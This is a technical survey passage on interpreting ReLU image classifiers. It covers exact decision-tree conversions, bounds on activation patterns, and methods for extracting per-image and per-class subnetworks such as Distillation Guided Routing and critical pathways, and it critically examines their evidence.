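| x₁ − x₂ > 0? | x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0? | Formula for y at the leaf | Class 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 1.5 | x₁ > 0.75 |
| Yes | No | x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 |
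| No | Yes | (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5 = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 | never |

For the point (0.9, 0.3), the network's hidden units output 0.6 and 0.2, so y = 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the network predicts class 1. In the tree, the point passes both tests and reaches the first leaf, where y = 2 × 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.3. If every leaf must hold a class instead of a formula, the first three leaves each need one more test, so the tree has seven leaves.

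A deeper network has combinations of states that no input can produce. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the two hidden units above, and add a second-layer unit that computes ReLU(2h₁ − h₂). If only the first hidden unit is active, the new unit's input is 2h₁, which is positive, so the new unit is active. If the first hidden unit is inactive, the new unit's input is −h₂, which is never positive, so the new unit is inactive. The new unit can be in either state only when both hidden units are active, and the tree then needs one more test, x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 > 0. The three units therefore have five possible patterns instead of eight.

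### The sizes of exact trees for small networks

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) turned the construction into an algorithm called EC-DT (exact-convertible decision tree). For each hidden unit, the algorithm splits every leaf in two, so a network with ten hidden units starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. To write out the rule for a leaf, it goes through the layers, sets the outgoing weights of inactive units to zero and multiplies the remaining weights together. This turns every test on the path into a weighted sum of the inputs.

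Nguyen and colleagues applied EC-DT to networks with two hidden layers of five units, trained on 16 public datasets. The trees had the same accuracy as the networks on all of them. On a dataset of satellite images, both averaged 89.21%, while ordinary trees fitted to the networks' predictions averaged 85.05%. An exact tree also reproduces the network's mistakes. On a dataset for classifying colours as human skin or not, the networks and their exact trees averaged 94.43%, while ordinary trees trained on the true labels reached 99.87%.

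After pruning, the exact trees had between 9.5 and 80.9 leaves on average. Pruning relies on the available examples, so only the unpruned trees are guaranteed to match the network's output on every input.

The rules are long even for these tiny networks. An ordinary tree fitted to a network's outputs on the skin dataset has a rule with three conditions (blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231). A corresponding EC-DT rule has eleven conditions, nearly all on weighted sums of the three colours, such as −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are harder to interpret and suggest drawing them as regions on a colour chart, which works for three inputs but not for thousands.

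OpenBox, the method in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, runs the training examples through the network instead of building the whole tree. For each new pattern of active units, it stores the linear formula for the corresponding region and the inequalities that define that region. If a later input produces a pattern that no training example did, OpenBox can add it then.

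*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends the equivalence to convolutional layers, skip connections, normalisation and recurrent networks. A convolutional filter may be active at some positions and inactive at others, so every position needs its own test, which uses only the part of the image that affects that position. Aytekin also includes smooth activation functions, but a single unit with such a function needs infinitely many branches, which he concedes might not be useful.

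His simplest example is a network with four hidden units that learned to approximate y = x². Its units use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero. The tree starts with 16 leaves and ends with five. At least ten are unreachable, for instance because their path requires x to be both below −1.16 and at least 0.32.

| Network | Hidden units | Conceivable patterns | Patterns or leaves found |
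|---|---|---|---|
| x² (Aytekin) | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Points inside or outside a circle (EC-DT) | 10 | 1,024 | 13.4 on average |
| Satellite images (EC-DT) | 10 | 1,024 | 80.9 on average |
| Ankle boots or bags (OpenBox) | 10 | 1,024 | 78 |
| Coats or pullovers (OpenBox) | 10 | 1,024 | 23 |
| Artificial points in a plane (OpenBox) | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 |

The algorithm in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) avoids creating unreachable branches. Before adding a test, it uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to check whether any input on that path could pass the test and whether any could fail it. If only one outcome is possible, it leaves the test out. Once the states of all the ReLU units are determined, it adds tests that compare the network's outputs until only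 one action can have the highest score.

Chang and colleagues converted controllers for two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart, in less than a minute each. The smallest car controller, with one hidden unit, became a tree with three leaves. They prove that the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent depends on the number of inputs. In a network with two hidden layers, doubling their width raises the bound by a factor of 16 for the car controller, which has two inputs, and 256 for the pole controller, which has four. The bound is not useful for photographs because they have far too many inputs.

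### How large the tree for VGG-16 would be

VGG-16 has 13,555,712 ReLU units, because each filter counts once for every position in its feature map. The first convolutional layer alone has 64 filters at 224 × 224 positions, or 3.2 million units. If all combinations of states were possible, the tree would have 2^13,555,712 leaves, a number with about four million digits. Max pooling would add more tests to find the largest value in each window. Aytekin calls a tree "already intractable" when a single layer has 64 units.

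The true number of patterns is far smaller, partly because the states of earlier units restrict those of later ones, as in the example with five patterns instead of eight. The number of inputs also sets a limit. In a network with one hidden layer of m units and n inputs, each unit's boundary is a flat surface in n-dimensional space, and m such surfaces divide the space into at most

Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ (m choose i)

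regions. Three lines in a plane, for example, form at most seven regions, not eight. When m is much larger than n, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!.

In deeper networks the boundaries can bend, which in principle allows many more regions. But *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that networks with random weights have on average at most (T × units)ⁿ/n! patterns per unit of volume, where T depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the constants, but not directly on the number of layers. To exceed this, a typical unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which requires either very large gradients or closely coordinated ones. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on MNIST and counted the patterns on planes through the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of units and changed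 little during training. For a network with three layers of 20 units, that is about 1,800 patterns, out of 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) conceivable on/off combinations.

For VGG-16, which has 150,528 inputs, the formula mⁿ/n! gives roughly 10^360,000 patterns. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem excludes networks that reuse weights, as convolutional layers do. The number of patterns cannot exceed the number of different images of this size, which is about 10^362,500 if each colour value has 256 levels.

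Real photographs would produce even fewer patterns. The networks that distinguish types of clothing have 784 inputs and eight units in their first layer, so the geometry would normally allow all 256 combinations in that layer alone, yet OpenBox found only 78 patterns across both layers in one network and 23 in the other. This is probably because pictures of clothing occupy a small part of the input space. In VGG-16, the ImageNet contest's roughly 1.28 million training photographs can produce at most that many patterns. But VGG-16 has so many units that almost every photograph would probably have its own pattern, and a new photograph would match none of the stored ones.

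Even one leaf of this tree would be unreadable. Its formula needs a weight for every pairing of the 150,528 inputs with the 1,000 classes, about 150.5 million weights, which is more than the 138 million in the network. The path to the leaf could contain millions of tests, and the tests for the deepest units would combine pixel values from the whole image.

A decision tree takes more space than the network it reproduces because it repeats on every path what the network stores once. In the opposite direction, *Locally Constant Networks* (Jaakkola and Lee) shows that a network needs only M units to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share weights.

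### Finding or checking a smaller equivalent

An exact conversion does not necessarily give the smallest exact tree. Chang and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a small network whose tree has three leaves: action 1 if x₁ is at most 0, action 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 0.001, and action 3 if x₁ is higher. A tree with the single test x₁ > 0.001 would make the same choices. The extra test checks whether the hidden unit is active, which does not affect the action.

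No efficient general method is known for finding a much smaller exact tree for an image classifier, if one exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys the closest results, which concern ensembles of decision trees such as random forests. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether two trees give the same output for every input, by comparing their leaves. Checking whether a single tree always agrees with an ensemble is NP-hard, and so is finding the smallest tree that does.

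Checking that a tree is equivalent to a network is also hard for ReLU networks, which these theorems do not cover. The simplest possible tree is a single leaf that always predicts class 0. Checking that it matches a network means ruling out every input that would make the network predict class 1. A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle so that only a solution produces class 1, so this check is as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. Counting a ReLU network's linear regions is no easier. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that with two or more even a good approximation is hard to compute.

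NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers handle many practical instances. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that find units that are always active or always inactive, and use them to simplify the network without changing its output. Each such unit halves the number of conceivable activation patterns. One can also require exact agreement only on plausible inputs, which makes the task easier but gives up the guarantee on all other inputs.

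### What exact trees are useful for

A tree with perfect fidelity to a network is not necessarily a usable explanation of it. The network's list of weights also reproduces every answer and is far shorter than the tree, but it is not a usable explanation.

Exact trees are still useful for verification, where software has to prove that a controller never fails under stated conditions and nobody needs to read the tree. A surrogate tree with 99% fidelity cannot support such a proof, because a failure may lie in the remaining 1%. Anything proved about an exact tree also holds for the network. Chang and colleagues found that exact trees made one type of verification up to 21 times faster for the car and twice as fast for the pole. In another test, with the smallest car controller, the software could analyse up to 38 time steps within 60,000 seconds using the network and up to 64 using the tree.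 Both gains were measured on controllers with two or four inputs.

People can also learn about a very small network by reading its tree. The five formulas in the tree of Aytekin's x² network apply to regions that are not symmetric around zero, so the network did not learn that x² is symmetric. The formulas also show how the network will fail outside its training range of −2.5 to 2.5. Above x = 1 it computes 3.47x − 2.83, so at x = 4 it outputs about 11 instead of 16.

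For an image classifier, a researcher can examine one leaf without building the tree. Running VGG-16 on a photograph shows which units are active, and the gradient of a class score gives the 150,528 weights in that class's formula. Simonyan and colleagues used the same gradient to approximate the score near one image. The formula is exact within the photograph's region, but a small change to the photograph may move it into another region with a different formula.

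## Subnetworks extracted for a single image

A photograph activates only some of a network's ReLU units, and not all of those matter to the prediction. Several methods therefore look for a small subnetwork that gives the same prediction as the full network for one photograph. This subnetwork can be much smaller than one that has to handle every image, because it doesn't need the parts that recognise other things. But it explains only one prediction, and another photograph of the same class may get a different subnetwork.

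### Distillation Guided Routing

In 2018 Wang and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called Distillation Guided Routing. It keeps the network's weights fixed and multiplies each channel's feature map by a single number, called a gate. A gate of 0 removes the channel, and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. The 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 channels, so the result for one image is a list of 4,224 gates.

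For an image x, the method looks for the gates λ that minimise

−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σ_k |λ_k|, with every λ_k ≥ 0.

Here pᵢ is the probability that the original network gives class i, and qᵢ is the probability from the network with gates. The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes gates towards zero, and γ is 0.05. The true label does not appear, so the method can also be applied to the network's mistakes. It works as follows:

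1. Run the original network on the image and record its probabilities and top answer.
2. Set all gates to 1.
3. Take 30 steps of gradient descent on this one image. After each step, move any gate outside the range from 0 to 10 to the nearest limit.
4. Consider only the steps at which the gated network gave the original top answer, and keep the gates from the one with the lowest value of the formula.
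5. If there is no such step, set all gates back to 1, which restores the full network.

The number of training steps affects the subnetwork's size. With the paper's learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, and assuming the usual form of momentum, the penalty alone takes 29 steps to bring a gate from 1 to 0. A channel with no effect on the output therefore closes just before training stops, and a longer run would probably close more channels.

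Wang and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They also report results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 in the supplementary material.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy, before and after | Top-5 accuracy, original | Top-5 accuracy, subnetworks | Average kept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 55.81% | 78.65% | 77.21% | 22.43% |
| VGG-16 | 70.79% | 89.99% | 88.54% | 13.51% |
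| ResNet-50 | 75.42% | 92.58% | 89.14% | 12.02% |

Steps 4 and 5 guarantee that top-1 accuracy doesn't change, so the kept share is more informative. For VGG-16, it varies by 4.19 percentage points around its average. If this is the standard deviation across images, and a full network counts as a kept share of 100%, the method fell back on the full network for at most about 0.2% of images. For nearly all the others, it found a much smaller set of channels that gave the same top answer.

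These small sizes depend partly on gates above 1, which amplify a channel. In the earlier example, a layer has activations 5, 1, 3 and 2, and the score is the sum of the first three minus the fourth, or 7. Keeping only the first channel gives a score of 5, but a gate of 1.4 on that channel restores the score to 7, even though the other three channels also affected it in the original network. Wang and colleagues allow gates above 1 to compensate for the changes in activations that the gates cause. The method therefore rescales parts of the network as well as selecting them. It would not meet Hamblin and colleagues' definition of extraction, which allows each weight only its original value or zero.

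The paper compares Distillation Guided Routing with two simpler methods, which repeatedly remove the 2% of remaining channels or weights with the smallest values and stop when the top answer changes. Both kept about 89% of VGG-16. The comparison favours Distillation Guided Routing because it can amplify the channels it keeps and can continue towards a smaller subnetwork even when the top answer is temporarily wrong.

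### Removing the selected channels

To test whether the selected channels matter, Wang and colleagues switched them off in the otherwise intact VGG-16. An average subnetwork has about 570 channels. Switching off the 1% with the largest gates, about six channels per image, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92. Switching off all the selected channels brought accuracy close to zero.

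Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a control in which random channels are removed. Wang and colleagues compared removing the largest gates first with removing the smallest first, but both orders cover only selected channels. Losing six random channels out of 4,224 would probably do little damage, so the first result suggests that the largest gates mark important channels. The second result is harder to interpret, since losing 570 random channels might also ruin the network. A comparison with the six most active channels would also show whether the gates provide any information that the activations alone do not.

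Even with these controls, the test would show only that the network needs the selected channels, not that the other 3,650 or so contribute nothing when the whole network runs.

Wang and colleagues also used the list of gates as a description of the image. In high layers, images of the same class tend to have similar gates. Among photographs of tench, a fish, the gates separated side views of the fish from anglers holding one. In a survey covering 100 classes, people found gate-based groups more consistent than groups based on the network's last pooled activations in 52% of comparisons, and less consistent in 22%.

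The gates also helped to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Such an image has gates like those of the unaltered picture in the lower layers, but in the higher layers its gates become more like those of the class the network mistakes it for. These results show that the gates contain information about the image and the network's answer, but they may not describe how the network reached that answer.

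### Datapaths

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a related method for explaining adversarial images, such as a picture of a panda that a network takes for a monkey. They wanted to compare the units and connections responsible for the prediction on the normal picture (its "datapath") with those responsible for the prediction on the altered one. Choosing the most active units did not work well. In ResNet-101, the most active feature map on a photograph of a sheepdog responded to a ball in the picture.

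They therefore define the critical units as the subset N_s that minimises

(p(x) − p(x; N_s))² + λ|N_s|²,

where p(x) is the network's prediction, p(x; N_s) is the prediction when only the units in N_s are used, and |N_s| is the number of these units.

There are far too many subsets to try, so Liu and colleagues simplify the problem. They select whole feature maps instead of single units, and treat each layer separately while leaving the others intact. Each feature map j gets a number z_j between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it is critical. Finally, they estimate the change in the prediction from the gradient:

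p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ Σ_j (1 − z_j) a_j·(∂p/∂a_j).

Here a_j holds the activations of feature map j, so each term is the product of activation and gradient described in the first section. The gradients need to be computed only once.

The sum can be zero even when the removed feature maps matter a great deal. If one of them raises the predicted probability by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their effects cancel, and the datapath would leave out both an important reason for the answer and an important reason against it. The method also solves each layer with the other layers intact, so the selections from all layers together may not preserve the answer.

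Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), who extended this work under the same title, replaced the squared size with |N_s| and optimised the selection by gradient descent, as in Distillation Guided Routing. They also showed that the best datapath may not be unique. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they found two almost equally good datapaths for the same picture of a deer, each containing a different feature map that responded to the deer's head. A reader who saw only one datapath could wrongly conclude that the network had a single detector for deer heads, or that the other detector played no part.

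Two similar images may get different datapaths by chance, which makes comparing images difficult. Cao and colleagues therefore extract datapaths one after another and add a penalty for differing from the earlier ones. The penalty reduces accidental differences, but it also creates some of the similarity between datapaths.

They had no known correct datapaths to test against, so they counted how often an adversarial image's datapath moved away from the unaltered image's datapath and towards that of the class the network mistook it for. For each adversarial image, they looked at the five images of the mistaken class with the most similar datapaths. Across 100 classes, this pattern appeared an average of 0.21 times per adversarial image, compared with 0.12 times for Distillation Guided Routing. But finding an expected pattern more often does not mean the datapaths are more accurate, especially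 when the method encourages similarity.

### How unused units can take over

Distillation Guided Routing and datapath extraction both reward a subnetwork for being small and giving the right output, but neither checks whether its units did the same thing in the original network. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows that this approach can fail badly because of "dead" units, whose activation on the image is zero in the original network. A dead unit may be inactive only because another unit suppresses it through a negative weight, so it can become active when pruning removes that other unit.

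For example, suppose that two units in one layer have activations h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 on some image. The next layer has two units,

u = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and v = ReLU(1.5h₁ − 4h₂),

and the class score is u + v. In the original network, u is 3 and v is dead, because its input is 3 − 4 = −1. The score is therefore 3. Now remove h₂ and u. The input to v rises to 3, so v becomes active and the score is again 3. The subnetwork of h₁ and v matches the original score exactly, although v contributed nothing to it. The part that the original network did use, consisting of h₁, h₂ and u, also gives 3, but it has three units instead of two. A penalty on size would therefore favour the wrong explanation.

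Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to show how far this can go. It estimates each unit's effect on the output by multiplying the unit's activation by its gradient, removes the units with the smallest effect, recalculates and repeats. Dead units would normally be removed first, since their estimated effect is zero. This algorithm keeps any unit whose estimated effect is exactly zero, so dead units remain in the network and can become active later.

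The algorithm was tested on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. When it kept 10% of the network, about 69% of the units in the resulting subnetworks had been dead in the original network. A search for a small subnetwork with the same output can therefore select mostly dead units. The test doesn't show that ordinary pruning does this, because the algorithm deliberately protects dead units.

Distillation Guided Routing did much better. When the gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the selected units had been dead in the original network. When they started at random values between 0 and 1, the selected units matched the original network's active units less closely, probably because random gates disturb the activations from the start, whereas gates of 1 initially leave them unchanged. Wang and colleagues did not discuss their choice of starting value, but it greatly affects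 which units are selected.

Khakzar and colleagues' results therefore count more against the objective than against the published method. They say that subnetworks found by starting the gates at 1 still roughly contain the critical units, which would explain why Wang and colleagues found meaningful patterns in them. Khakzar and colleagues' formulas also give each unit its own gate, while Wang and colleagues use one gate per channel. A channel is dead only if it is inactive at every position in the image, so the 8% may not apply to channels.

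A subnetwork without dead units can still misrepresent the network. The amplified channel in the earlier example was active all along, but it alone supplied the contribution of four channels.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a 2026 study, suggests a stricter test.

If the removed parts of a network do not matter, restoring some of them, fully or in part, should not change the output. In the example above, restoring h₂ makes v inactive again, and the score of the wrong subnetwork falls from 3 to 0. The right subnetwork lacks only v, and restoring v changes nothing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues, without measuring it, that subnetworks from earlier methods that use a learned mask directly as the ablation are very unlikely to pass such a test. The same test would suit Distillation Guided Routing.

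### Choosing units by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking units by how much they contributed to the original network's output and keeping the highest-ranked ones. The simplest measure of a unit's contribution is how much the output changes when that unit alone is removed. This measure can mislead when two units do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing while the other remains.

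The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with this by considering every combination of the other units. For unit j in a layer of N units, it is

φ_j = Σ_C [|C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N!] × [Φ(C with j) − Φ(C)],

where C runs over all sets of other units in the layer, and Φ(C) is the network's output when only the units in C are present. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two units is present, and 0 otherwise. Removing either unit alone has no effect, but each has a Shapley value of ½.

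A layer of N units has 2^(N−1) such combinations for each unit, so an exact calculation is impossible for VGG-16. Khakzar and colleagues use two approximations. The faster one is a Taylor approximation, the absolute value of activation times gradient. The other is integrated gradients:

c_j = a_j ∫₀¹ [∂Φ(αa)/∂a_j] dα.

Integrated gradients scales the activations from zero up to their actual values, in 50 steps in these experiments, and averages the gradient over those steps. The result can differ greatly from the Taylor approximation. Suppose the output equals a unit's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the activation is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the Taylor approximation gives the unit no contribution, although removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients multiplies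 the average of ½ by the activation of 2 and gives the correct contribution of 1.

Both approximations multiply by the activation, so they give dead units a contribution of zero. Khakzar and colleagues prove that the exact Shapley value of a dead unit is also zero. Removing a unit means setting its activation to zero, and a dead unit's activation is already zero, so removing it has no effect, whichever other units in the layer are present.

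The proof's result depends on keeping all earlier layers intact. If the combinations could also leave out units from earlier layers, the dead unit v in the example above would have a Shapley value of 0.5, because it adds 3 to the score whenever h₁ is present and h₂ is missing. Keeping the earlier layers intact seems better for explaining what the network did on a given image.

### The evidence for contribution-based selection

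Khakzar and colleagues first restricted VGG-16 to the selected units and generated images that maximised its response. For a photograph of figs, with 2% of units kept, contribution-based selection produced images that showed figs. Most pruned subnetworks produced images resembling noise, but Distillation Guided Routing with gates initialised at 1 did not. These individual examples do not show a clear advantage over Wang and colleagues' original method.

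The main numerical evidence comes from maps of important pixels. Khakzar and colleagues hold the unselected units at their original values and calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels through the selected units only, which they call the pathway gradient. To evaluate it, they delete the pixels it ranks highest from the images, retrain a network on what is left and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for different numbers of deleted pixels and summarise the accuracies as the area under a curve. A lower area is better because it means the deleted pixels contained more of the information needed for classification.

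| Map of important pixels | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap (bird photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, Taylor | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 |

The pathway gradient is much better than the two methods that work directly on pixels, and about as good as Grad-CAM, a widely used method that combines a network's last feature maps. This supports the view that the selected units respond to relevant parts of the image. But Khakzar and colleagues did not calculate pathway gradient maps for subnetworks found by pruning, because they considered it senseless, so the test doesn't compare the two ways of selecting units.

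Contribution-based selection also doesn't show that the selected units are enough to produce the answer. All other units keep their original values, so the output on that image is the same whichever units are selected. This method looks for units that mattered when the whole network was present, whereas Distillation Guided Routing looks for channels that are sufficient when the rest are removed. A good explanation would probably need both properties.

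### What zero stands for

All these contributions are measured against a baseline of zero. Khakzar and colleagues argue that this baseline makes more sense for units than for pixels, because a ReLU unit with an activation of zero has not detected its feature, while a black pixel can be an important part of a picture.

This assumes that a missing feature provides no evidence, which is not always true. In the four-channel example, the fourth channel counts against the class and has an average activation of 1. If it is inactive on another photograph, the score is 1 higher than it would be at the channel's average activation, but with a zero baseline the channel's contribution is zero. If the channel detects stripes, its inactivity could be the main reason the network classifies an animal as a horse and not a zebra. Contribution-based selection with a zero baseline could never list that reason.

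Zero can also be an unusual value for a unit that is nearly always active. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note that researchers have criticised setting units to zero as arbitrary, since such values may never have occurred in training. Using each unit's average value instead avoids some of this problem, but a layer in which many units have their average values at once may be just as unusual.

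### Recent methods for single images

Later methods mostly select units by contribution. *NPC* (2022), for example, takes the units in each layer with the largest positive relevance to the decision, and a parameter sets how many to include.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, select one unit per layer to form a path. Starting at the first layer, they add the unit in each layer that most increases a joint score for the whole path. In ViT-B-16, a vision transformer with 12 layers, setting the 12 selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 2.40%, and doubling their activations raised it by 2.04%. Setting the most active unit in each layer to zero had almost no effect. In MAE-B-16, which has nearly the same structure but different initial training, setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 26.50%.

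The choice of score helps explain the gain from doubling. The score measures influence on the probability of the image's labelled class, so the selected units tend to push the network towards the correct answer, even on images it misclassifies. To explain a mistake, a researcher would need to score units by their influence on the probability of the class the network predicted.

The joint score is also questionable. Ordinary integrated gradients multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's gradient, but the joint score multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients. Suppose a path has two units with activations 1 and 3, and the output equals the first activation and ignores the second. Removing both units lowers the output by 1, but the joint score is (1 + 3) × (1 + 0) = 4. A very active unit with no effect on the output can therefore raise the score. For ViT-L-32, a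 larger transformer, the average score was 1.0086, although no ablation can change a probability by more than 1. The removal test does not depend on this formula, so it still shows that the selected units matter more than the most active ones.

For each image, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, train a small network to produce a mask over the pixels. The mask should keep as small an area as possible while the classifier still gives the same answer, with similar probabilities and similar activations in several layers. The answer should also stay the same when random noise fills the removed area. They then run the masked image through the classifier, keep the channels with the strongest activations in each layer, and draw the connections between them.

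Matching the internal activations addresses part of Khakzar and colleagues' criticism, because a unit that was dead on the original image adds to the training loss if it becomes active on the masked one. Masking can also remove distractions, such as the ball next to Liu and colleagues' sheepdog. But the activations match only approximately. On one photograph of a dog, ResNet-18 gave its answer a probability of 0.26 for the full image and 0.53 for a version that kept about 5% of the pixels. Masking had removed evidence against the answer, so the masked image does not explain why the probability was so low on the original.

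The evidence for EXP-CAM consists mostly of examples, and Suhail and colleagues chose different settings for each. The weight on making the mask small, for instance, ranged from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade. They describe the resulting circuit as sufficient for the prediction, but their procedure does not include running it with the other channels removed.

### Agreement beyond the tested image

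A subnetwork that matches the original network on one photograph may fail on a nearly identical one. Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers, extracting one subnetwork for each of 100 batches of images. Their algorithm removes units or filters one at a time by setting them to zero, as long as the class scores stay within a set distance of the original ones. One version checks this only on the sampled images, while the other uses verification software to prove it for every image within a small distance of them.

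| Images | Circuit size, sampled images only | Share of these circuits that also hold nearby | Circuit size, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

More than half of the ordinary circuits failed on all four datasets, although adding a few parts was enough for a guarantee. Circuits were also sensitive to the replacement values. When Hadad and colleagues replaced the removed activations with other values that the network can produce on nearby images, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages still matched the original scores. Distillation Guided Routing checks its subnetworks on a single image with a single replacement value, so its results don't show whether the subnetworks would withstand a change in either. However, it requires only that the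 top answer stay the same, which is easier than preserving the scores.

The proofs take a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes with verification and a quarter of a second without, and current verification software cannot handle the largest networks. A weaker safeguard that takes less computation is to use one mask for all images of a class, so that the mask has to work on many different photographs.

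Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. In one of their examples, a network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts equal 1, and its output always equals x₂. The first part, v₁, equals x₂, and the next two, v₂ and v₃, both equal x₁. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ gives the right output but fails if any one part is removed, so an algorithm that removes one part at a time would stop there. However, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out, so removing both leaves v₁, which is correct on its own.

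A fourth part, v₄, is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ. Together, v₂ and v₄ also give x₂ for every input, and neither can be removed. This circuit shares no parts with v₁, but each reproduces the network's output perfectly.

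## Subnetworks extracted for a whole class

A class-level mask keeps the same parts of a network for every image of a class. If it works, it supports a stronger claim than a collection of masks for single images. A working mask for zebras, for example, suggests that the network has a fixed set of parts for recognising them, and that these parts also suffice for zebra photographs not used to find the mask.

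### Learning one mask for many images

To find such a mask m, a researcher minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f_m(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · size(m).

Here f_m is the network with only the parts in m, and yᵢ is 1 if the original network assigns image xᵢ to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ sets the penalty for each extra part. The n images have to include other classes, because a subnetwork that labels every image "zebra" would classify every zebra image correctly.

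A mask for one image only has to reproduce one answer, so many unrelated masks may succeed. A class mask has to reproduce the answers for hundreds or thousands of images. It can still overfit the images used to train it, but a researcher can detect this by running the same mask on new images. Single-image masks don't allow this test, because each new image gets its own mask.

The method assumes that images of one class use mostly the same parts of the network. Khakzar and colleagues cite a report that the active units overlap significantly within a class. Where they don't, the class mask has to cover every variant. For example, if a network recognises side views of a tench with some channels and anglers holding a tench with others, the mask has to include both sets, and it won't show which channels are used for which kind of image. Hamblin and colleagues met this problem with a channel that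 responds to both terriers and metal objects. They grouped the images that activated it and extracted a smaller circuit for each group.

### Early results, with and without retraining

Three early methods moved from subnetworks for single images towards shared or class-dependent ones. Yu, Qin and Chen cut a ten-class network down to a detector for one class (*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2018). Li, Ji and colleagues trained networks to switch filters on and off according to the image's class (*Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, 2019). Hamblin and colleagues looked for one mask that preserves a single channel's activations across images of all classes.

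| Method | Network | Kept share | Result | Weights retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 10% of filters in the last six convolutional layers | Accepts 98.6% of the class's images and 11.0% of others | No |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 | 34% to 65% of filters, depending on the image | Accuracy falls from 93.17% to 93.08% | Yes |
| Hamblin and colleagues | AlexNet trained with a sparsity penalty | 50% of the kernels that feed the channel | Correlation above 0.99 for all 896 channels tested | No |

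Yu and colleagues ranked filters for a class by multiplying each filter's average activation on the class's images by the size of the class score's gradient. They kept 52 of the 512 filters (about 10%) in each of the last six convolutional layers and set the constants in the output layer to zero. They kept every filter in the first seven convolutional layers, so the subnetwork has about 35% of the network's 4,224 channels. Keeping fewer than 10% of the filters in the upper layers could make accuracy collapse.

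If all ten classes are equally common, about half of the images that the subnetwork accepts belong to other classes. Yu and colleagues scored the subnetworks by class but did not compare their answers with the original network's. They also report no control with randomly chosen filters. They conclude that the paths for different classes hardly overlap, but this can only be true of the upper layers, since all ten subnetworks share the lower ones completely.

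Li and colleagues added a small module to nearly every convolutional layer of a trained network. Each module uses the average of each incoming channel to select which filters to run. They trained the modules and the original weights together, with extra terms in the loss, one of which favors filter choices from which the class label can be predicted. On ImageNet, this lowered VGG-16's top-1 accuracy from 71.59% to 71.51% and ResNet-18's from 69.76% to 67.62%.

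When ResNet-56 was retrained with only the modules and a penalty on the number of active filters, 0.24% of the filters were on for some images and off for others. Adding the term for class labels raised this to 29%. The class-dependent paths therefore come mostly from the new training, and they describe the retrained network rather than the original.

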